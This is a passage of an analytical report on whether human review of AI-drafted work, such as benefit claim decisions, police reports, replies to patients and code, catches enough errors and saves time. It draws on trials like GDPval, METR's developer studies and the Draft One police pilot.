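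AI can itself create the extra volume. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes AI agents that produced research notes, drafts and proofs in a few weeks that the two researchers estimate would take them months to review in full. An office whose caseload depends on how many people apply is better protected than a research group or a patent office, where anyone with a model can add to the work awaiting review.

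A reviewer who reads the draft before the case file starts from the model's conclusion and may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. The trial in Pakistan cannot show how strong this anchoring is, because it compared doctors who had bad advice with doctors who had good advice, and some of the gap between the groups arose because the first group lacked useful help.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. In it, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. In 17 of the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer. Lack of knowledge does not explain these changes, because the physicians had just answered the same questions correctly.

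**Loss of skill.** Staff who only review may gradually lose the ability to do the task, and with it the ability to recognise a bad answer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* discusses a study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After their centres introduced AI assistance, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4% before.

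The study has serious weaknesses. It followed only 19 endoscopists, and the patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. Research on pilots is better established. Automation leaves their manual flying skills largely intact but weakens their ability to notice what is going on, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next, and reviewers depend on much the same abilities.

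*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) expresses the danger as a formula. The evidence available for checking an output is the sum of a baseline, the contribution of any automated checker, and human skill multiplied by the number of inspection steps. For a fixed rate of false alarms, the chance of missing an error rises as this sum falls. The rate has to be fixed because a reviewer who rejected everything would miss nothing. A good automated checker can make up for declining human skill, so an office may not notice the decline until the checker fails. Having every reviewer write some decisions by hand each month seems a sensible precaution, and it would also keep the office's estimate of h up to date.

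### When a correction adds an error

So far, every correction has been sound. In practice a reviewer can find an error and repair it badly, or change a draft that was right. If f is the share of repairs that fail and g is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer spoils, the escaped error rate becomes:

p(1 − d) + pdf + (1 − p)g

The last term can easily be the larger of the two additions, because most drafts are already correct. Suppose the office has extended review to 7.5 minutes and reached a catch rate of 87.5%, which leaves 100 wrong decisions a month. Staff redo the 700 rejected drafts by hand, and at their usual error rate of 0.8% they get five or six of them wrong. If they also wrongly change one in 200 of the 9,200 correct drafts, that adds 46 errors. The office then issues about 150 wrong decisions a month, and would need a catch rate of about 94% to get back to 100.

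The physicians in Chanda's study made harmful changes often enough to matter. After seeing the AI's answer, they corrected 110 of their wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The ratio may differ in an office where people review a model's drafts rather than revise their own answers.

Failed corrections can also keep an organisation from reaching its error target. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which AI flags likely errors in food aid payments and people correct them. In the simulation, 21 jurisdictions reach the target if reviewers correct every real error that the AI flags. Only 17 reach it if reviewers correct 60% of those errors, and the failed corrections still take up review time.

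For these reasons, an office should audit decisions after correction, including some that reviewers changed. A log of the errors found does not show how many new ones the reviewers introduced.

### Which remedies work?

**Training** is the easiest remedy to organise, but its effects are small. Cochrane, a network that pools the results of medical trials, found low-certainty evidence from one trial of 418 reviewers that trained reviewers detect about 0.55 more errors than untrained ones. In the BMJ programme, both trained groups found more major errors than the untrained group soon after the course. Six months later the advantage was no longer apparent, according to ASAPbio, a scientific-publishing non-profit. Emails reminding reviewers to check items on a reporting checklist made little or no difference to how completely the papers reported their methods and results. Training can still help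 reviewers who lack specific knowledge, such as the rule change in the earlier example.

**Warning signals** have stronger support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. The suggestions for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, a traffic light and a rating that averaged the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

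The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case traffic-light signals together, so its results don't show which of them helped. If most of the benefit came from the signals, the remedy depends on how well other models spot errors, and a green light on a wrong answer could make a reviewer less careful.

**Source links** should make errors quicker to find, which would lower κ in the curve. If links cut the office's κ by a third, from 3.6 minutes to 2.4, a five-minute review would catch 87.5% of errors. Chanda's experiment shows a danger in relying on links, although the physicians' ratings of whether the AI's sources supported its answer were informative. The AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support from at least one source, and on 65.8% of the others.

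But some wrong answers also appeared to have support, and physicians resisted those much less often. Physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign support at random, so the hardest questions may account for part of the difference. Everyone saw the sources, so the experiment can't show whether links are better than no links.

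Explanations have a similar limitation. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not restore their accuracy. A link helps most when it leads to the exact line that settles the matter, such as the date on a medical certificate for a claim decision, and the reviewer reads it.

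Reviewers can try to guard against anchoring by **forming an answer first**, which means reading the file and noting a decision before opening the draft. Chanda's physicians did this, and more than a third of those who were right at first still switched when the AI contradicted them. There was no comparison group to show whether they would have switched more often without this step. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis both as a first opinion and as a second opinion, so the benefit of AI doesn't depend on letting people see its answer first.

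This method is slow because a reviewer who decides each claim independently does most of the manual work. The office could reserve it for claims where a mistake would do the most harm, or ask reviewers to write down only the outcome and the amount before opening the draft.

**Workload limits** directly address fatigue and time pressure. If the curve holds, the office needs to limit each reviewer to about 60 drafts a day instead of 90, which requires 50% more reviewers to handle the same claims. The patent evidence suggests that time per case affects quality, although it comes from observing promotions, not from a trial of workload limits.

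Hiring alone may not be enough where volume keeps growing. Naito calculates that if the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the point at which they fall behind by only 2.6 years. Naito proposes capping the load that enters review, measured by countable features such as page count. The office could instead cap the number of drafts per reviewer and let a queue build up, which makes the shortage visible before quality drops. Neither cap helps much if reviewers gain from finishing early, an incentive problem that a later section covers.

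**Seeded errors** are wrong drafts that the office plants in the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. The experiments with patient messages and scientific papers used planted errors to measure catch rates, not to test whether reviewers who expect planted errors become better at finding real ones. They plausibly do, because seeding makes errors less rare and shows reviewers what they missed, but for now the case for seeding is that it measures catch rates.

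Planting 100 errors a month adds only about eight hours of reading. If reviewers catch 75 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 65% to 83%, which is enough to show that review falls short of 87.5%. The office must withdraw the planted drafts before anyone sends them out.

The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how the errors in his test compare with those in real papers, and an office that plants only misspelt names will learn little about whether its reviewers catch wrongly applied rules. The office can avoid this by planting errors that auditors found in earlier drafts, in the same proportions. If reviewers then catch 80% of the planted errors and giving them more time does not raise that figure, the model's error rate has to fall from 8% to 5% before review can meet the tolerance.

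## At what error rate does checking take longer than doing the task by hand?

A longer review catches more errors, but it also uses up the time the model was supposed to save. Under full review, the office spends V minutes reading every draft and R minutes redoing each wrong draft that a reviewer finds. The average time per decision is therefore:

V + p × d × R

Manual work takes H, so review saves time as long as this sum is less than H.

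The claims office needs 7.5-minute reviews, which catch 87.5% of errors, to reach its tolerance of 1%. Reviewers reject 7% of all drafts (87.5% of the 8% that contain errors). Each rejected draft takes 12 minutes to redo, which adds an average of 0.84 minutes per decision. A decision therefore takes 8.34 minutes on average, compared with 12 by hand, so the office saves about 610 hours a month on 10,000 decisions.

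### How bad can the model get?

If the office kept its original five-minute review while the model got worse, the time per decision would be 5 + 9p minutes. That would reach 12 minutes only when p was about 78%, and by then 19% of the decisions the office issued would be wrong. Careless reviewing also lowers the calculated time, because a reviewer who misses an error spends no time fixing it. A fair comparison has to keep the error rate of the finished work at the tolerance and let the review take longer as the model gets worse.

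The break-even point follows in four steps.

1. To meet the tolerance, reviewers must catch a share d = 1 − T/p of the errors, as before.
2. On the detection curve from the previous section, that takes V = κ × ln(p/T) minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm and κ is about 3.6 minutes.
3. Reviewers reject p × d of the drafts, which equals p − T, so repairs add R × (p − T) minutes.
4. The two ways of working take equal time when κ × ln(p/T) + R × (p − T) = H.

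With the office's numbers, the last line becomes 3.6 × ln(p/0.01) + 12 × (p − 0.01) = 12. This equation has no simple algebraic solution, but trying different values of p gives about 16.6%.

| Model error rate | Catch rate needed | Review (minutes) | Repair (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 4% | 75% | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| 8% | 87.5% | 7.5 | 0.8 | 8.3 |
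| 12% | 91.7% | 9.0 | 1.3 | 10.3 |
| 16.6% | 94.0% | 10.1 | 1.9 | 12.0 |
| 20% | 95% | 10.8 | 2.3 | 13.1 |
| 40% | 97.5% | 13.3 | 4.7 | 18.0 |

When the model gets five drafts in six right, review and repair take 12 minutes per draft, the same as doing the task by hand, so this is the break-even point. Most of that time goes to reading, since reviewers have to search every draft thoroughly to find the bad ones. At an error rate of 40%, review and repair take about 18 minutes, and manual work is clearly faster.

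The 16.6% depends heavily on the office's particular numbers. The next table changes one of them at a time.

| Change | Break-even model error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16.6% |
| Tolerance of 2% | 25% |
| Tolerance of 0.8%, to match the staff's own error rate | 14% |
| Tolerance of 0.1% | 2.6% |
| Repairs take 6 minutes instead of 12 | 20% |
| Reviewers find errors faster (κ of 2.4 minutes) | 32% |
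| Reviewers catch only a third of errors in five minutes | 2.6% |

Halving the repair time helps much less than speeding up the search for errors by a third. The last row assumes that reviewers catch about the same share of errors as the doctors who edited AI-drafted patient messages. If the claims office's reviewers caught no more than that, reaching the office's tolerance with the present model would take almost 26 minutes a draft, and the office should go back to manual work.

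The limit on the catch rate described in the previous section can rule out review at a lower error rate. If reviewers can catch at most 90% of errors, review cannot meet a 1% tolerance once p exceeds 10%, which is well below the rate at which review becomes slower than manual work.

### A test on professional tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) includes a similar calculation with measured times. Its benchmark consists of work tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a quote for a customer or writing up an investigation. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and completed them. Other experts from the same occupation then compared the model's work with the human's, both unlabelled.

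An appendix estimates how long a task takes if an expert tries the model once, checks the result and does the work from scratch if it is not good enough:

model time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

Let w be the share of the model's outputs that graders judged better than the expert's. On the 220 tasks analyzed, doing a task by hand took 404 minutes on average, and reviewing the model's output took 109. Trying the model first saves time only if w × 404 is more than 109 plus the model's running time in minutes. Even with a negligible running time, w must exceed about 27%. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task, which raised the threshold to 28%.

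| Model | w | Speed, one try | Speed, unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Experts took longer with GPT-4o than without AI, at about 464 minutes per task, and slightly less time with GPT-5, at 360. GPT-5 could produce a deliverable 90 times faster than an expert, but checking its work and redoing the failures eliminated almost all of that advantage.

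The appendix describes w as the rate at which the model's work was better, but w seems to include ties. A chart reproduced in TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* shows 38.8% for GPT-5 and 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, and Patwardhan and colleagues describe the Claude figure as wins and ties combined. Counting ties makes sense here, because an organisation has no reason to redo work that is as good as an expert's.

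GDPval's break-even is much higher than the claims office's, since the model can fail on 73% of tasks before checking takes longer than doing them by hand. One reason is that checking a GDPval task takes about a quarter as long as doing it, while a 7.5-minute review takes more than 60% as long as writing a claim decision. The other is that GDPval's formula uses the same review time for every model and assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad output. The same formula, with a fixed 7.5-minute review, would put the claims office's break-even at an error rate of 37.5%, more than twice the 16.6% that holds when review has to lengthen to meet the tolerance.

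### Why retrying can make things worse

An expert who dislikes the first output can ask the model for another instead of doing the work by hand. Each attempt costs one run of the model and one review, and succeeds with probability w. If the expert keeps going until something passes, the average number of attempts is 1/w, so the expected time is:

(model time + review time) / w

GPT-4o would need eight attempts on average, at about 110 minutes each. The total is 882 minutes, more than twice the 404 minutes the task takes by hand. Dividing 404 by 882 gives the 0.46×.

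The break-even for w is the same as with a single try, because in every attempt the expert spends about 110 minutes for a chance w of avoiding 404 minutes of work. Repeated attempts therefore increase whatever time a single try loses or saves on average. With GPT-5, they increased the saving.

This reasoning assumes that a second attempt is at least as likely to succeed as the first. In practice, a failure suggests that the task is hard for the model. Suppose a model succeeds 78% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. Its average is 39%, the same as GPT-5's, but after one failure the next attempt has only a 14% chance of success. That is well below 27%, so the expert should stop after one try, even though the average is above 27%.

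Patwardhan and colleagues point out that their formula may also err in the other direction by penalising retries too heavily, because people usually improve the prompt after a failure and get quicker at checking the same task. Which effect is larger will vary by task. An organisation can find out by recording how often second attempts pass, and can limit attempts in the meantime.

### What counts as a failure?

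Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. When other experts rated outputs on which GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". In about 23% of the ratings, the expert preferred the model's version, unlike the original grader. In about 29%, the expert called the output bad or catastrophic.

GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so if these ratings are representative, roughly 18% of all its outputs were unfit for use. An organisation that redid only those would spend about 185 minutes per task and work 2.2 times as fast as without AI, compared with 1.12 times if it redid every output that lost. The choice of standard therefore mattered more than the difference between any two models in the table. In the conference version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues attribute losses to factual errors in 2.2% of all GPT-5's outputs, to missing content in 5.4%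 and to broken formatting in about 5%. Some of those faults would take minutes to fix, but the formula adds the full 404 minutes for each.

About 3% of the rated failures, or nearly 2% of all outputs, were catastrophic, which the researchers define as harmful or dangerously wrong. Their examples include a wrong diagnosis and a recommendation to commit fraud. The time formula treats a catastrophic output the same as an ugly slide, adding one redo only if the reviewer notices it. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately high in some fields. A later section estimates the cost of errors that reviewers miss.

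Some of the other limits favour the model and some count against it:

- The human times are the experts' own reports. Other professionals in the same occupation checked and corrected them, but they could still be too high or too low.
- The review time comes from graders who were ranking two or more outputs for a study. A reviewer who has only one output to read might be faster, and one who has to sign it off might be slower.
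- The analysis charges the model for review but assumes that nobody reviews the human work and that it is always good enough. In many offices a supervisor would check it.
- Two graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so a real reviewer would probably accept some outputs that a colleague would reject.

### What newer models change

These speeds are for models that newer ones have since overtaken. Brand and Burnham (2026) reported in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

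The April figures appear to be the latest published shares of wins and ties against human experts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, uses a version of the test run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, which compares outputs in pairs and gives each model a chess-style Elo rating. Human experts' work scores roughly 1,000 points on that scale, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 1,748, but OpenAI's table gives no share of wins or ties that could serve as w. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, include no GDPval score. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, with 1,866 points, but this newer scale uses another model as its reference point and so does not show how the leader compares with a person. The share of wins and ties has probably risen since April, because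 GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 250 points more than GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's July table. Newer models do not always do better at this work, however, as GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

None of this changes the break-even point, which depends only on how long review and manual work take, but the best models are now far above it. At 84.9%, and using the 2025 times, a GDPval task would take about 170 minutes plus a few for the model, which is roughly 2.3 times as fast as an expert working alone.

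Of those 170 minutes, 109 are review. Even if the model never failed, the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking, so the speedup could not exceed 404/109, or about 3.7×. With 7.5-minute reviews, a perfect model would make the claims office only 1.6 times as fast. To go faster, the office would have to make each check quicker or check less, which requires evidence that the model is good enough to go unchecked. Brand and Burnham likewise expect workers to spend a larger share of their time checking AI output as models improve.

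AI may do worse on an organisation's own task than on the benchmark. GDPval supplies all the information needed in the prompt and attached files, whereas office work often involves finding out what the task is and where the relevant documents are. GPT-5 did worse when the prompts were cut to 42% of their original length on average, and it struggled to work out the missing context. Win rates were also highest on tasks that took people less than two hours and fell as tasks got longer. An audited error rate on the organisation's own cases is a much better guide than a general score of 85%.

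### Costs the formula leaves out

At the model's current error rate, using it with full review saves the claims office 3.66 minutes per decision compared with doing the task by hand. Any other time spent on using the model must be less than this for the office to still save time.

The programmer Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, proposes a version of the retry formula that includes the time spent writing prompts and waiting for output. The formula adds these to the checking time and the software cost, converted into minutes, then divides the total by the manual time multiplied by the chance of success. A result above 1 means that using the model wastes time. In Glyph's example, a task takes 45 minutes by hand, writing the prompt and checking the answer take five minutes each, and the model runs for one minute. The result is 0.49 if the model needs two attempts on average, 0.98 if it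 needs four and 1.22 if it needs five.

If only checking took time, the model in this example would need an 11% success rate to be as fast as doing the task by hand. With the time for writing the prompt and waiting for the output included, it needs about 24%. This extra time matters most for one-off tasks, where each job needs its own instructions. The claims office can use one prompt for every claim and have the drafts ready before staff arrive, so prompting and waiting add almost no time per decision.

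People can do other work while a model runs, so they lose less time waiting, but they then need time to refocus when they return. Reviewers also spend time opening the draft beside the case file and recording their decision. If all this added one minute per claim compared with manual work, the office's break-even error rate would fall from 16.6% to about 14%. Two extra minutes would lower it to about 11%.

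**Software** was free in the running example. Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a task in its main index at $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Either amount is small compared with the $361 of expert time in an average GDPval task. But if a claims clerk's time costs $30 an hour, $3.26 buys six and a half minutes, which is more than the office saves on a decision. A short claim decision should cost much less than the tasks in the index, which are hard and require long runs. Review stays cheaper than manual work as long as each draft costs less than about $1.83.

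Training reviewers takes the most time at the start. At 8.34 minutes per decision, the office needs about nine full-time reviewers. A 20-hour course for each would take 180 hours, less than a third of what the office saves in one month. An office with 500 claims a month would save about 30 hours, so training two people would take more time than it saves in a month, and regular audits of the review would take a larger share of the remaining savings than at the bigger office.

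**Help from colleagues** is easy to miss because it doesn't appear in the reviewer's own hours. Glyph describes a junior programmer who believes a model's wrong answer, builds on it and eventually needs a senior colleague to sort out the result. Both people's time should count as time spent checking. In the claims office, an experienced clerk's time would count too if new reviewers regularly brought that clerk doubtful drafts.

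Glyph also argues that people who rely on memory underestimate the time they lose, because they soon forget spending ten minutes on a useless answer but remember a prompt that saved four hours. The office should therefore take its review and repair times from system logs or a timed sample, including the drafts that reviewers gave up on, and time the manual work in the same way.

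## What have trials found when people check AI drafts instead of doing the work?

The break-even formula is only as accurate as the times an office enters. Trials that timed people at several kinds of work with and without AI found widely different results. AI cut the time programmers took by 56% in one trial and increased it by 19% in another.

### Transcription

*The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency* (Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues, 2016) describes an early experiment on when machine drafts slow people down. Online workers transcribed recordings of TED talks, either from scratch or by correcting speech recognition transcripts in which 15% to 55% of the words were wrong. In the main study, with 160 workers, correcting took longer than typing from scratch once more than about 30% of the words were wrong. A smaller study, in which 16 workers each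 handled transcripts of varying quality, pointed to the same threshold.

Correcting a transcript takes more steps than typing one from scratch, because the worker also has to read the draft, notice where it differs from the recording and decide what to change. Many workers also kept bad transcripts for too long. Even when more than half the words were wrong, only about 43% of workers cleared the text and started again, and those who had seen good transcripts were less willing to give up on poor ones. The same may happen in an office whose drafts are mostly good, so it should tell reviewers when to discard a draft.

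The 30% is a share of words and the claims office's break-even of 16.6% is a share of drafts, so the two can't be compared. A transcript counts as one wrong output whether 30% of its words are wrong or it contains a single serious mistake.

Speech recognition now does much better than this in good conditions. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, ran a clearly spoken German video through ten systems and picked an average transcript, in which 9.3% of the words were wrong. Accents, background noise and specialist vocabulary can still raise the error rate considerably.

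When 9.3% of the words are wrong, correcting the transcript should be faster than retyping it, but may not make it accurate enough. Twenty groups of three people corrected the transcript live, without pausing the video, and on average reduced the share of wrong words only to 6.2%. Deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers found captions with 2% or 5% of the words wrong easier to understand than captions with 10% or 15% wrong. Correctors who could pause the recording would probably catch more errors but take longer.

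### Police reports

Axon, the dominant supplier of body cameras to US police, sells Draft One, which turns a camera's audio into a draft report for the officer to edit and sign. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested it in Manchester, New Hampshire. They registered their analysis plan, then randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use the tool and 43 to write reports as usual. The department's records system logged when officers opened and submitted each of 755 reports.

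The researchers found no significant time saving in any version of the analysis. The 95% confidence intervals below follow from their published standard errors.

| Reports included | Average without AI (minutes) | Change with AI (minutes) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 111 | −29.7 | −107 to +48 |
| All but the longest 5% | 47 | +2.9 | −4 to +10 |
| Under four hours | 51 | +2.1 | −6 to +10 |
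| Under one hour | 30 | +0.4 | −3 to +4 |

The first row was the planned analysis, but its estimate is too imprecise to show much. The team had expected a standard deviation of about 47 minutes, but a few reports that took extremely long raised it to more than 500. The other rows are more precise, but they exclude reports based on how long they took, which could hide an effect on long ones. Another analysis kept every report but gave extreme times less weight. It estimated a time saving of about 2%, with an interval from 20% faster to 20% slower.

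Axon advertises a much larger effect, an 82% cut in report-writing time at the police department in Fort Collins, Colorado. Officers estimated that figure themselves, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* The Manchester trial is strong evidence against a saving that large, at least in Manchester.

It is weaker evidence against the 20% saving that Fresno's police chief estimated. Miller reports in *Can AI help police do their jobs?* that the chief had no scientific way to calculate the saving, and that Fresno used the tool only for misdemeanours, where drafts may need less work. Axon told Miller that departments save about 23 minutes per report on average. When Proof News asked about the independent research, Axon replied that its figures reflect the experience of many agencies and that Draft One had saved 2.2 million minutes over 100,000 reports. That is 22 minutes per report,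 nearly half the time an ordinary Manchester report takes. The total depends on an estimate of how long the reports would have taken without the tool, and Axon offered no comparison group to support that estimate.

Editing is one likely reason for the result in Manchester. According to Techdirt, officers had to cut irrelevant material, fix mistakes and add missing facts, and Lieutenant Matthew Barter, who worked on the study, said typing the report was easier. Officers also still had to enter details of every person and piece of evidence by hand, and the logged times include that work. Many already used templates for common offences, so they had less typing for a draft to replace.

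The trial tested a 2024 version of the tool, built on GPT-4, in one department. Officers learned to use it from a 17-minute video. A newer model might make fewer mistakes, but it would not remove the data entry.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, decided not to adopt Draft One for now after a free three-month trial. Early, in *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports*, quotes a deputy chief who had hoped for significant savings but found that reviewing the drafts reduced them. The audio also left out anything an officer saw but didn't say aloud. Manchester seems to have moved to another product. Manchester Ink Link's *Manchester Police testing new AI software as possible time-saver for officers* describes Draft One as a past pilot and lists a different AI tool, Police Narrative, among those in use. In Grover Beach, California, an officer told New Times that he saved five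 to ten minutes on reports that took two to three hours, and the department judged $65 per officer per month too expensive.

Other departments are satisfied with the tool. Officials in Boulder, Colorado, told Boulder Reporting Lab (2024) that it was saving time and improving reports. The city's police chief later extended it from minor incidents to all reports after prosecutors praised the quality of its reports, according to the US Justice Department's COPS Office.

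The ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes AI police reports, describes a later experiment in which 92 senior officers rated 80 reports without knowing that Draft One had drafted 20 of them. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile. Accuracy was one of five qualities they rated, and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.038), so the result needs repeating. The experiment found no reliable difference in overall quality.

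### Replies to patients

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), the Dartmouth study of AI-drafted replies to patients, measured editing rather than time. It used 144,000 of its 146,000 conversations as training data and tested the models on sets of 100 to 300 messages. A language model trained for the purpose compared each draft with a clinician's own reply. By this measure, the best drafts reduced editing by 25% to 26%.

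Dartmouth's news article credits the 26% to adapting the AI to how individual physicians write. The paper recommends this but tested only general methods, such as telling the model which themes clinicians usually cover. The case for individual adaptation is that using one clinician's reply as the draft for a different clinician reduced editing by only 24%. A model that writes like a typical doctor may therefore be close to the limit of what a shared style can achieve.

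The 26% also has an unusual baseline, which is deleting the whole draft and writing from scratch. With the best commercial setup, a draft contained about 43% of what the clinician wanted to write, but only 20% of the draft was usable. If a doctor wanted to send ten sentences, the draft would be about 21 sentences long. The doctor would keep four, delete 17 and write six, making 23 changes. Deleting the whole draft and writing ten sentences would take 31 changes, so editing takes 26% fewer. A doctor who started from a blank page would have only ten sentences to write and no draft to read.

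Studies that timed clinicians found that AI drafts saved little or no time. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, the median reply took 157 seconds when clinicians wrote it without a draft, 153 seconds when they kept at least a tenth of the draft and 171 seconds when they discarded nearly all of it. Those who kept more of the draft spent less time writing and more time reading. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in each group may have differed.

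*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* has a better comparison, with 52 physicians who received drafts at some point and 70 who did not. Across 10,679 replies, physicians with drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. Their replies also got longer, which might serve patients better. Median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds in the group that got drafts first, and from 21 to 23 seconds among physicians without them.

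### Software

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tested how AI affects programming speed in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time cleaning up its code, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026).

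Lijo reanalysed the data and found that the size of the slowdown depends on the averaging method. The typical task took 19% longer with AI, while total hours rose by 24%. With a method better suited to so few developers, the confidence interval for the 19% figure just includes zero. The data are also consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks, so the average doesn't show that AI slowed most of them.

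METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for ten developers from the first trial (95% confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new recruits (15% reduction to 9% increase). In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that they don't trust these estimates because 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others refused to take part at all. The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR thinks AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

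In a newer pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those randomly assigned to Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't measure the gain over manual work. But if Fable 5 were no faster than working by hand, people using Opus 4.6 would be taking about 1.8 times as long as they would without AI. That is hard to believe given the second experiment, at least for a task like this one, where a developer can check each change by timing the program.

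Larger estimates depend on stronger assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to calculate that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that each line is as good as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) describes research on coding agents that found about 18% more code warnings and 39% greater complexity, which could mean more repair work later. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but it is still unclear how much they improve on manual work once later repairs are included.

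### Where was AI-assisted work clearly faster?

A randomised trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, is a counterexample to METR's first result. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that developers hired through a freelancing site all did the same self-contained programming task, and those with Copilot finished in 56% less time (confidence interval 21% to 89%). They were also seven percentage points more likely to complete the task successfully. That difference was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that they traded quality for speed.

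Lijo sets this trial beside others that measured both time and quality.

| Work | Time with AI | Quality with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained programming task | 56% less | Success rate 7 points higher, not significant |
| Writing tasks | 40% less | Grades 18% higher |
| Consulting tasks that suited the model | 25% less | Scores 30–34% higher |
| A consulting task chosen because the model did it badly | 18–30% less | 14–25 points more wrong answers |
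| Physicians' reasoning about cases | About two minutes more per case | Scores 6.5% higher |

The two rows on consulting come from the same research, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, and both show a time saving. But on the harder task, only 60% to 71% of consultants with AI got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without it. Measuring only time would have missed this drop in accuracy. The task looked like ordinary consulting work, so the consultants had little warning that the model would do badly.

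### Why do people feel faster when the clock disagrees?

In METR's trial, AI increased the time developers took by 19%. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Most of the Manchester officers thought Draft One made them faster. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

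Barter's explanation is that editing a draft takes less thought than writing, which feels like saving time. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), a programming experiment, partly supports this. Participants without AI reported more time pressure, effort and frustration, but those with AI found the work slightly more mentally demanding. Only 14 people worked without AI, compared with 62 with it, so small differences are weak evidence.

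People also have nothing to compare their own time with. An officer who edits a draft for 45 minutes doesn't find out how long the report would have taken to type. People often do something else while the AI runs, which made it hard for some developers in METR's study to say how long they had spent on a task.

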